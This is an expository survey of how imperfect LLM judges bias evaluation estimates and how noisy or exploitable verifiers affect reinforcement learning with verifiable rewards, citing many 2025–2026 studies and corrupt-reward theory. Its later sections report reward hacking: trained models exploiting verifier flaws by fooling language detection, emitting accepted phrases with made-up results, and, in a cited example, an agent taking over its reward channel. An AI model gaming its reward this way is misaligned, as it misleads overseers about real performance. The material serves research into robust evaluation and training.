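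Suppose the judge with limits of 90 and 80 per cent accepts 50 per cent of one system's answers and 57 per cent of another's. The true shares lie between 37.5 and 55.6 per cent for the first system and between 46.3 and 63.3 per cent for the second. These intervals overlap, so they alone don't show which system is better. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the second is better by between 7 and 10 points. If the rates may differ, the judge would have to accept more than 64.4 per cent of the second system's answers before the developer could be sure that it is better.

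The assumption of shared rates can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without the final choice and assessed whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the labels for the sample used to measure the judge's error rates, a job people would normally do. The table gives percentages, and the estimates are medians over resampled data, so the gaps don't always match the columns exactly.

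| Measure | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 | |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

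The judge accepted about 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's, so it scored Gemma, the better model, well below Qwen. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates, as a team that already has labels for an older model might do, made the mistake much worse because it divided a misleading gap by a *J* of only 0.38. Using each model's own rates avoided the false assumption that the rates were the same, but *J* for Gemma was about 0.09, so the result was too uncertain to use. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

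PPI++ starts with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of each model's output. It then adjusts this share based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the remaining answers and on the sample, giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size.

On mathematics questions, Gemma led the other model by only 0.3 points, and the difference in *J* between them was small enough to be due to chance. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that the rates are the same, especially when the systems are close. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, with its uncertainty, before using shared rates. This requires labels for every system,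 so sharing rates then avoids much less labelling.

### Judge errors that depend on what an agent does

A judge can have different error rates on two systems even if it doesn't know which system it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. The judge reads an agent's trajectory, the record of those actions and their results. The paper cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but 18 to 48 per cent in the longest third. That analysis doesn't show that length itself causes the errors.

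Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of short successes, 50 per cent of long ones and 10 per cent of all failures. The developer measures the judge's error rates on a sample in which half the successes are long, and finds that it accepts 70 per cent of successes, so *J* is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Agent A succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks, and 80 per cent of its successes are long. Agent B succeeds on 50 per cent, and 20 per cent of its successes are long. The judge accepts 38.8 per cent of A's attempts and 46 per cent of B's. The correction turns these into estimated success rates of 48 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, which reverses their true order.

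Ameur and colleagues derive the error of the corrected rate for any agent:

error = [θ × (*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ) × (*f* − *f*₀)] / *J*₀

Here *s* and *f* are the shares of this agent's successes and failures that the judge accepts. *s*₀, *f*₀ and *J*₀ are the same quantities in the calibration sample, the labelled sample on which the developer measured the judge. In the example, the error is −12 points for A and +10 for B. The order reverses whenever the errors favour the worse agent by more than the true gap between the two agents.

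Ameur and colleagues tested this correction in a simulated benchmark of four agents. They gave it the exact error rates for the calibration sample, so the only remaining problem was applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the correction did not produce the correct full ranking in any of 250 runs.

A developer could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21 per cent of the trajectories they wanted to grade belonged to kinds with enough labels, and with 4,800 labels, 80 per cent did. If the judge's error rates are unknown for some kinds, the success rate on those kinds could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In one of their examples, such kinds made up 20 per cent of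 trajectories, so the identified set for the overall success rate was 20 points wide, from 44.5 to 64.5 per cent.

They recommend a random audit, in which people label a random sample of each agent's attempts. A statistical model predicts the outcome of every attempt from the trajectory and the judge's verdict. For each audited attempt, the method adds to the prediction the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of auditing that attempt. With a 10 per cent audit, each difference counts ten times, to represent the attempts that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the human labels are correct and no attempt's label was used to predict its own outcome. In the benchmark with four agents, the method reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points.

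### Why a panel of judges may not help

We can also use several judges and estimate their error rates from how often they agree, without human labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is good, one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

With three judges, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. Their frequencies must add up to one, which leaves seven independent numbers. Under independence there are also seven unknowns, namely the true share and two error rates for each judge. The covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they agree than chance would produce, is

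θ(1 − θ)*J*₁*J*₂

and the other pairs follow the same pattern. A similar measure for all three judges together equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃. Squaring this and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every *J* and leaves

(1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

This determines θ except for whether it is above or below one half. The sign of the three-way measure shows which, if every judge has a positive *J*. Ameur and colleagues give this derivation and note that two judges are not enough, because they supply three numbers for five unknowns.

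If the errors can be dependent, good and bad answers can each have any distribution over the eight patterns. There are then 15 unknowns and still only seven numbers to determine them. The earlier argument about a judge whose verdicts don't depend on quality now applies to the whole panel, so the true share could again be anything.

Wrongly assuming that judges are independent can also make a bad panel look perfect. Suppose the three judges are copies of one judge, which accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. They always agree, so the Dawid–Skene method estimates their error rates as zero. If they accept 50 per cent of answers, it estimates that 50 per cent are good, although the true share is 42.9 per cent.

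Real judges are not exact copies, but their errors overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

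9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, a panel of such judges would be worth at most 2.6 votes, however large it was. The panel's majority vote was right on 72 per cent of the 1,000 questions in the main set, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7 per cent, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

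Newer judges with different designs also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compare ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They checked the verdicts of three language models on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. Some of the 84 may not be real errors, since the raters disagreed on most of the items that had several human raters. Pooling the judges' verdicts gave no clear improvement over the best single judge.

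Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of short successes and 40 per cent of long ones, and its repeated verdicts are independent within each kind. A majority of three then recognises 97 per cent of short successes but only 35 per cent of long ones. This wider gap can make the ranking of agents worse.

A developer can allow for some dependence by assuming a limit on it. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the true share was 52.5 per cent and the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2 per cent. Allowing for the simulation's actual amount of dependence gave an interval from 41.3 to 59.7 per cent. The developer can't work out the limit from the judges' verdicts, so it has to come from outside evidence, such as human labels.

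A panel is still useful if the developer has separate limits on each judge's error rates. Each judge's verdicts then give a valid interval for the true share, and the share must lie in all of these intervals, even if the judges' errors are dependent. This requires recording which judge gave which verdict. In the toxicity example, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, and treated the measured accuracies as limits. Together, the three intervals placed the share between 49.7 and 70.7 per cent, which was no narrower than the interval from GPT-4 alone. When they kept only the number of judges that flagged each response, the interval widened to between 34.8 and 73.1 per cent, because the weakest judge's votes counted as much as the best judge's.

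### Calibrating the judge on human labels

Calibration means comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels to estimate its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes a complete procedure. People and the judge grade the same sample of answers, and the developer calculates the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge then grades a much larger set, and the developer uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust the result for those error rates. The corrected result has a confidence interval that reflects chance variation in both sets.

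When the larger set is very large, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from calibration. The standard error is then approximately

(1/*J*) × √[(1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁]

where *f* and *s* are the shares of bad and good answers that the judge accepts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of 100 good answers, 20 per cent of 100 bad ones and 50 per cent of the large set. The estimated share is 42.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7.3 points on either side. Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

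They show that dividing the calibration labels unequally can shorten the interval. The best ratio of bad to good answers is roughly

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-negative rate)

which is about 1.4 in the example. The procedure estimates this ratio from a small pilot sample, with about ten answers of each kind. Here the gain is only about 0.2 points on either side.

Human labels alone would do slightly better in this example. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system itself, the interval would extend about 6.9 points on either side. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85 per cent of the time for its corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone. The judge must be even more accurate when the true share is close to 0 or 100 per cent. None of the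 seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

The procedure allows the share of good answers to differ between the calibration sample and the larger set, a difference that biases many other corrections, including the one behind PPI++. However, the procedure requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and they were not for Gemma or the simulated agents. Having people label answers from the system under evaluation avoids that problem, but a developer then needs new labels for each system, and perhaps again after further training changes its answers.

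### Estimating the limits from a small sample

With only a few human labels, the estimated error rates may be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this error by restricting the rates to plausible ranges. Subject to those limits, the method chooses the true share and the two error rates that together make all the data most probable, including the human labels and the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers.

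The limits on each error rate come from the human-labelled sample. The method first treats all values of the rate as equally likely, then updates on the labels and keeps the middle 75 per cent of the resulting distribution. For example, if the judge accepted 10 of 50 bad answers, the limits on the false-positive rate would be about 15 and 28 per cent. More labels narrow the range.

On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with existing methods. An extended version, which groups answers by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

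These limits are much less reliable than the cautious ones in the toxicity example. A 75 per cent range misses the true error rate about one time in four, so at least one of the two ranges will be wrong in roughly 44 per cent of cases. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get estimates that vary less from sample to sample.

They analyse the bias in the simpler case where the developer assumes a single value for each error rate. If either value is wrong, the estimate generally stays biased however much data the developer collects. Suppose the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 25 per cent when it is really 20, and relies almost entirely on the judge's verdicts. The estimated share in the running example then settles at 38.5 per cent instead of 42.9. The rarer good answers are, the more a mistake in the false-positive rate matters and the less a mistake in the false-negative rate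 does.

When data are scarce, fixing the rates at slightly wrong values can still be more accurate than estimating them freely, because the reduction in random error outweighs the bias. With enough data, free estimation is more accurate. The ranges that Shen and colleagues use in practice narrow toward the true rates as human labels accumulate, so the bias should shrink, although the proofs don't cover this case. More human labels don't correct a wrong limit that the developer has assumed.

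## Training models on rewards from an imperfect verifier

During training, each of the verifier's verdicts makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so its errors affect which answers it grades next. This makes some errors far more harmful in training than in measurement, where grading doesn't change the system's answers. However, a developer who only wants to train a model may not need to know the verifier's error rates, because training mainly needs good answers to receive higher rewards than bad ones.

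In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to the same question, between 4 and 16 in the experiments below, and a verifier scores each one, usually with a 1 or a 0. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

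Suppose a group has eight answers, two of them good. Without errors, each good answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each bad one has −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one bad answer, that answer and the two good ones each get 1.29. If it instead rejects one good answer, that answer gets −0.38 and the other good one gets 2.65. A single error therefore changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none of them, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

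### How the share of bad answers changes

In January 2026, Rad and colleagues worked out where such updates lead on average. Their simplest model follows one question and assumes random errors. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are bad. Good answers earn an average reward that is higher by *J*, so their average advantage is higher by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The share of bad answers then changes at the rate

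d*p*/d*t* = −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *t* counts training steps and η is the learning rate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice for two reasons. The model's preference for good over bad answers changes fastest when it produces both, and a given change in preference has the largest effect on *p* when both are common.

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

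- If *J* is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
- If *J* is zero, there is no systematic change.
- If *J* is negative, the share of bad answers rises towards one.

In all three cases, a model that never produces a good answer to the question does not change, because training has nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when *J* is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. The equation gives this figure when half the answers are bad and both error rates are 25 per cent, but the same verifier slows learning about ninefold when only 1 per cent of the answers are bad. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as bad answers become rare, which magnifies the remaining signal. σ stays large if the verifier keeps rejecting good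 answers. Late in training, cutting the share of bad answers to a tenth of its value multiplies the number of steps needed by about ten if there are false negatives, but only by about three if there are none.

The result also assumes training without a penalty for departing from the starting model. With a penalty, the share of bad answers levels off where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and this point depends on *J*. For example, suppose the starting model gives bad answers half the time, and training with the penalty and a perfect verifier would reduce this to 7 per cent. With the same penalty, a 20 per cent false-positive rate and a 10 per cent false-negative rate, the share levels off at 12 per cent, however long training continues.

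Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of unit tests, used no penalty and ran each setting five times. The table shows the percentage of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved |
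|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 12.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of learning changes at *J* = 0, as the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so the experiments don't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

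The two runs with *J* = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The equation can explain this for a model that is usually wrong. On a problem that the model solves about one time in eight, a verifier with only false negatives rarely gives any reward, so σ is small and learning is more than twice as fast as with only false positives. Once the model is usually right, the equation predicts that false negatives do more harm, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

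### Noise on whole groups and on single answers

Error rates alone don't determine how much random noise slows learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four kinds of noise at the same rate. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each answer by the share of tests it passed. The noise could flip single test results, all three results for one answer, the results of one test across a group of 16 answers to the same problem, or every result in the group.

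They studied the last kind in most detail, training Qwen3 8B three to six times at each noise level and checking the models on 90 other problems with accurate tests. Without noise, the average score at two late checkpoints was 89.0 out of 100. With 20 per cent of groups flipped, the average was within one point of that, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30 per cent flipped, the observed loss was 2.0 points. The loss in the runs' best scores was also about 2 points at 30 per cent, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.7, but it rose to 8 points at 40 per cent and 30 points at 50 per cent.

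The evidence does not fully support the paper's title, because the intervals include noticeable losses and reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

A model can still learn when some groups have their rewards flipped. Flipping turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which exactly reverses every advantage in the group. If a share *f* of groups is flipped, the average advantage is 1 − 2*f* times the correct one. This multiplier, which equals *J*, is 0.6 at 20 per cent noise and 0.4 at 30 per cent. The average update therefore still points in the right direction, provided that the errors are redrawn each time a problem comes up, as they were here.

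Noise on single answers did more harm. The table shows the best average scores with 10 per cent noise.

| What the noise flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Every result in the group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for one answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Most of these figures come from one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but both models did better with group noise than with single-answer noise. One likely reason is that flipping a single answer's reward can create a difference between equally good answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct. If the noise flips all 16 rewards, they are still equal, so the model doesn't change. If it flips only one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9 although it is as good as the others. With 10 per cent noise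 on single answers, at least one flip occurs in 81 per cent of groups.

Plesner and colleagues also show that two kinds of group noise with the same error rates can produce the same average update but different amounts of variation. If one random decision flips 20 per cent of groups, the advantages are right 80 per cent of the time and reversed 20 per cent. If separate decisions introduce false positives and false negatives, each at 20 per cent, the advantages are right 64 per cent of the time, reversed 4 per cent and zero 32 per cent, so the updates vary less.

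They then replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the verifier's rewards kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but a smaller share of what the 4-billion one accepted was correct. They did only one training run with each verifier, and each graded a different model's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The decline is nevertheless typical of a model that has learned to produce answers its verifier accepts instead of solving the problems.

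### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Results from other experiments seem to differ on how much noise a model can tolerate. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen mathematics questions. Without noise, Qwen-2.5-7B began at 5 per cent on the benchmark MATH-500 and peaked at 75.9 per cent. With rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, it reached 72.0 per cent. Training failed when rewards were flipped for 50 per cent of questions, where *J* is zero.

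Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to have little effect on final performance. Plesner and colleagues, using a different algorithm, later found the opposite. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction rather than the group's average, so a single flip doesn't directly change the advantages of the other answers.

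Another of their experiments suggests that the high tolerance partly reflects what the model already knew. They rewarded it for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking its answers, and its score still peaked at 70.2 per cent before declining. If training mainly brings out existing skills, even a poor reward may be enough. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at this kind of reasoning, tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 per cent of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level, where *J* is 0.4.

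Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined an experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys came within 5 points of one trained on correct keys. The wrong keys were a language model's supposedly incorrect answers, but 16.4 per cent of them were unusable as examples of noise, mostly because a question had several right answers or the checker had missed that two expressions were equal.

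After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 questions with wrong answer keys. On three sets of mathematics tests, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained with correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

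They found similar losses from ordinary human mistakes. In a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi, in their October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, attribute most of the conflict to the kind of error. Random flips affect different answers each time, while a wrong answer key causes the same mistake whenever its question comes up, so the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the particular wrong one. If the model ever gives that wrong answer, *J* is negative for that question. With wrong keys for a tenth of the questions, *J* can still average close to 0.9, but training pushes the model the wrong way on that tenth. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with 20 per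 cent noise, by contrast, *J* was 0.6 for every question.

The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment were answers that a similar model was likely to give. The model's average reward was therefore about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones. Training reinforced the model's existing mistakes, and it solved fewer test questions than before when given several attempts at each.

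Methods that correct for random noise don't solve this problem. Zhu and Kang tested one such method, given the true error rates, and four other improved algorithms in training with half the keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys.

The type of error doesn't explain every difference. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which purely random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and penalized the model for departing from its starting point, which can turn slower learning into a lasting drop in performance. They also omitted clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

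The choice of models also limits the evidence. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. In one test, when given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 55 per cent of the problems, compared with 4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Training it on random rewards alone raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points, but the gain largely vanished on newer questions. High scores on that benchmark after noisy training are therefore weak evidence that the verifier was good enough.

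### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira and colleagues tested how systematic errors in a verifier affect training. They trained two small models to add decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. The models solved about 20 per cent of the sums before training and about 90 per cent after training with an accurate verifier. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier.

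Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 100 per cent. One of the two models switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other learned to write answers whose language the detection software misidentified, which also let it earn rewards for correct sums.

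False positives were more dangerous. When the verifier accepted numbers close to the right answer, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning plateaued. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer, reduced the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

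Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain expression, and the outcome depended on which expression they chose. Gupta and Joshi quote accuracies of 85.6 per cent with an accurate verifier, 64.3 per cent with one expression and 0.6 per cent with another. The models adopted a whole style of answering that went with the expression, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. The first style still let the model work out the sum, while the second led it to present made-up results.

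The researchers tried to predict the outcome from an expression's conditional advantage, which is how good the answers containing it were before training, compared with other answers to the same question. Common expressions with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare expressions that went with good answers could spread and also cause a plateau, but rare ones that went with bad answers tended to disappear.

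With an accurate verifier in one step out of ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required it in every second step. In most cases the models still exploited the faulty verifier, learning to combine the pattern it wrongly accepted with correct work. The accurate verifier then supplied almost all the useful information.

These were artificial errors on a simple task, but models also find weaknesses in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi's synthesis includes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Five of the 10 training runs collapsed after the trained model discovered responses that the judge wrongly accepted. Egashira and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than fixed rules on a given set of answers but gave worse results in training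 because they were easier to exploit.

Not every systematic false positive has this effect. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points. Performance on new problems barely changed, and the wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. There is no general theory yet of how exploitable errors develop under GRPO.

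### Average and uniform bounds

The earlier rater who accepted every long bad answer had a *J* of 0.7 but scored those answers above good ones. The same problem can arise when the favoured kind of bad answer is much rarer. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of most bad ones, but always accepts one particular kind of bad answer. If that kind makes up 5 per cent of bad answers, then

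false-positive rate = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

*J* = 0.90 − 0.145 = 0.755

A good answer receives an average reward of 0.9, and the kind of answer that the verifier always accepts receives 1, so a model that maximises its reward will give only answers that are always accepted.

Training may at first seem to succeed for a long time. Rad and colleagues describe a simple learning rule that multiplies the share of each kind of answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage. The rule then rescales the shares to add up to one. The table shows the results of a version that uses average rewards directly, multiplying each share by exp(0.1 × reward) in each step before rescaling. Half the answers are good at the start.

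| Step | Good answers | Ordinary bad answers | Always-accepted bad answers | *J* for current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.755 |
| 56 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 0 |
| 300 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.1 |
| 600 | 5% | 0% | 95% | −0.1 |

At first, good answers mostly replace ordinary bad ones, so accuracy rises. But a growing share of the remaining bad answers are of the kind the verifier accepts. Accuracy peaks when *J*, recalculated for the model's current answers, reaches zero, and after that accuracy falls. The threshold in Rad and colleagues' theory still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the initial value of *J* doesn't show where training will end. Their prediction of steady improvement assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of bad answer at the same rate.

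The timing in the table depends on the learning rule. In plain GRPO, the change in a kind's share also depends on how common it already is, so a rare kind may spread much more slowly, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that the starting frequency matters. In their experiments with false positives, the verifier also accepted every correct answer, so a bad answer could at best earn the same reward as a good one. Here the verifier rejects 10 per cent of good answers, so false negatives that seem harmless can make an exploitable false positive worse, because a bad answer that is always accepted earns more on average than a good one.

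A tighter bound on the average doesn't remove the problem. If the verifier accepts at most a share α of bad answers, it can still accept up to a share α/*w* of one kind that makes up a share *w* of them, or all of that kind if *w* is smaller than α. With a bound of 14.5 per cent, the verifier could always accept a kind that makes up one in seven bad answers. With a bound of 0.1 per cent, it could still always accept a kind that makes up one in a thousand, and training could make that kind common.

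The developer needs a uniform bound, which limits the error rate for each kind of answer separately. Let *a* be the lowest acceptance rate for any kind of good answer, and *b* the highest for any kind of bad answer. If *a* is greater than *b*, every good answer has a higher average reward than every bad one, whatever mixture of answers the model produces. The bound can be loose. A verifier that accepts every kind of good answer 70 per cent of the time and every kind of bad answer 60 per cent of the time has a *J* of 0.1. Learning from it would be slow, but good answers would always have a higher average reward than bad ones. The verifier in the earlier example has a much higher *J*, but it gives its highest average reward to one kind of bad answer.

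The condition must also hold for each question, because a wrong answer key can reverse the rewards for one question while barely changing the average. For the reward to keep favouring good answers, the bound must hold for every kind of answer the model can produce. A rare kind may be missing from the sample on which the developer measured the verifier, but become common during training if the verifier wrongly rewards it. Errors on answers the model will never produce do no harm, because training cannot reinforce those answers.

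## Establishing that a noise bound holds

A bound on the noise is useful only if there is some reason to believe it holds. The feedback alone can't provide that reason, because any feedback is consistent with some combination of rewards and errors.

### Why the learner has to assume something

Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for programs that learn by acting. In their model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which can differ between states, turns it into the reward the agent observes. A household robot might observe accurate rewards in the kitchen but always observe a reward of 1 in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

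Suppose the agent knows nothing about the true rewards or the corruption. Take any possible world and replace every true reward *r* with 1 − *r*. Then change the corruption function so that it maps 1 − *r* to the observed reward it previously gave for *r*. The observed reward in every state is unchanged, so the agent behaves identically in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original world, it collects *t* − *G* in the reversed one.

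Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could collect in the original world. The highest possible total in the reversed world is then *t* − *m*, and the agent's regrets are

original world: *M* − *G*

reversed world: (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*

These regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so one of them must be at least half of that. If we start from the world where *M* − *m* is largest, this difference is the worst regret any agent could suffer, so no agent can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards. When the choice is between a state worth 0 and a state worth 1, an agent can guarantee half the worst possible regret by ignoring its rewards and tossing a coin.

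The same reversal works for the earlier judge that accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad", the verdicts stay the same but *J* changes from 0.7 to −0.7. So even the assumption that *J* is positive, which training depends on, must come from outside the verdicts.

### Rare errors of any size

Everitt and colleagues next looked for a realistic assumption that would make learning possible. A size bound seemed natural to them, but all their examples violated it. These included the boat, the shower, an agent that takes over its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum, and an agent that misreads a supervisor's action as a wish to stay in the current state. On a scale from 0 to 1, a size bound that allowed for such cases would have to be close to 1, and no two levels pass the 2*B* test once *B* reaches 0.5.

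They instead assumed that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have checked the equipment, and that at most *q* of the other, risky states are corrupt. The strength of this assumption depends on which states are taken to be safe and on the size of *q*. If no states are safe and *q* equals the number of states, the assumption allows any corruption.

Even a small *q* may not help an agent that reasons well. Suppose an agent can move freely between ten risky states and stay in any of them, and at most two are corrupt. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. After visiting every state, it stays in the one with the highest expected true reward. But the same observations also fit a world in which that state has a true reward of only 0.1 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1.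 That world has only two corrupt states, which is within the limit, and in it the agent gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best state.

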